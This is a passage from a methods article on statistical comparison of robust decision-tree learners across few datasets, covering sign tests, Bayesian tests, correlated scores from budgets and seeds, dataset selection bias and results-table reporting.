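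Dropping ties makes a small sample even smaller. MILP-warm beat GROOT on four datasets, lost on one and tied on three. Without the ties, five datasets remain, and even winning on all five would give a p-value of 0.06.

With few datasets, correcting for many comparisons can make a significant result impossible. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 36, which gives 0.0014. The smallest p-value that either pairwise test can produce with eight datasets is 0.0078. Comparing one new method with only the other eight raises the threshold to 0.00625, which is still below 0.0078. A non-significant result from eight datasets is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

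### Bayesian alternatives

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equal. Researchers usually want to know how probable it is that one method is better. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) recommends Bayesian tests that estimate this. With these tests, the researcher also states which differences are too small to matter, such as those below one percentage point.

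In comparisons on 54 datasets, the ordinary signed-rank test showed a highly significant difference between two variants of a decision tree learner. The differences were so small, however, that the Bayesian version of the test gave an almost 100% probability that the two were practically equivalent. For two other classifiers, the p-value was one in a million, but the probability that the better one led by a margin that mattered was 90%.

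These tests need a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data. Benavoli and colleagues used one that counts about as much as one extra dataset on which the methods perform equally. Changing that extra dataset to an extreme win for either method made little difference with 54 real datasets, but it would matter more with eight. The one-point margin is also a choice, and on dataset B in the first example it would cover a fifth of the whole range.

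Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, estimates the probability that a method will win on the next dataset. The obvious estimate, the share of datasets it has won so far, ignores much of the evidence, so Painsky also gives some weight to lower places. In Painsky's example with three methods and five datasets, one method wins once and comes second four times, while another wins twice and comes last three times. The first has fewer wins but a better average rank (1.8 against 2.2). Giving weight to lower places usually helps when there are few datasets, but it would mislead if a method always came second and never won.

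All of these calculations treat the datasets as independent draws from one population. If one method suits small datasets and another suits large ones, the overall probability of winning depends on the proportion of small and large datasets. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) mentions models for finding groups of tasks with different rankings, but with eight datasets each group would be tiny.

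### More budgets and seeds

Testing at several budgets produces more scores from the same datasets. Suppose a method wins on six of eight datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.29 in the sign test. If it wins at all three budgets on those six and loses at all three on the other two, counting every score separately gives 18 wins out of 24 and a p-value of 0.02. The extra scores add little evidence, because a case that an attacker can flip at a small budget also counts as a failure at a larger one.

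The 2022 tree comparison reports a standard error of 0.015 for MILP-warm's mean of 0.735, which matches a calculation that treats all 24 scores (eight datasets at three budgets each) as independent. Using one average per dataset gives a standard error of 0.023. Wrongly treating the scores as independent would also affect the significance tests. With nine methods, the critical difference in average rank is 4.25 for eight datasets but 2.45 for 24. The published gap between MILP-warm and TREANT is 3.58, so it would be significant only if each budget counted as a separate dataset.

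Random seeds and repeated splits of the data raise the same problem. Ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 results, but the training sets overlap heavily. With the correction that Benavoli and colleagues use, the average of those 100 results is about as precise as the average of eight independent ones. Demšar solves this by averaging all runs on a dataset into one score before applying the tests. Benavoli and colleagues' hierarchical model keeps the separate runs and allows for their correlation, so datasets with more precise results can count for more.

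Two studies may also share datasets. Seven of the eight datasets in the 2022 tree comparison were already in the 2020 one, so agreement between the two is not an independent replication.

### Choosing datasets and budgets

No significance test can correct for datasets chosen for their results. Suppose two equally good methods each win on 20 of 40 datasets. A researcher who reports only ten of one method's wins gets a 10 to 0 record and a p-value of 0.002. Demšar simulated a milder version by making datasets that favoured one method more likely to be drawn, and noted that doing this in a real evaluation would be cheating. Researchers can prevent this bias by fixing the selection criteria in advance and reporting every dataset that meets them.

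Convenience can bias the selection of datasets too. Vos and Verwer used public datasets from earlier work on robust trees, and acknowledge that nobody had collected them for research on attacks. The Haberman dataset, for instance, records whether patients survived after breast cancer surgery. Even results from many such datasets may not carry over to fraud or malware.

Choosing the budget after seeing the results is just as harmful. These are the 2022 scores on cylinder-bands, with the approximate ceilings implied by the rule that Vos and Verwer used to choose their budgets:

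| ε | Constant prediction | Ceiling | GROOT | LSU-MaxSAT | MILP-warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 64% | 91% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 0.28 | 64% | 82% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.45 | 64% | 73% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 64.3% |

Each of the three methods leads at one budget, so a researcher who reported only one budget could make any of them look best. The rule prevents this by setting the budgets from the features and labels before anyone trains a tree. The differences are also small in absolute terms. The test set has only 56 cases, so LSU-MaxSAT's lead at 0.45 is only two cases, but it would count for 0.4 after rescaling.

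### What a results table should contain

A table like this one gives readers the floor and the ceiling, without which they can't tell whether 68% is a good score. For each dataset and budget, a full results table should also contain:

- the number of test cases and the units of the features
- clean accuracy and robust accuracy for every method, including an ordinary classifier
- the variation between seeds or repeated splits
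- the number of runs that crashed or timed out, and the score each of them received

Any summary should use one value per dataset and report the average lead of one method over another, the uncertainty of that lead, and the numbers of wins, ties and losses. If different methods come first on the raw and rescaled averages, the researcher should report both. Publishing the individual scores as a file lets readers leave out a dataset, treat timeouts differently or apply another test.
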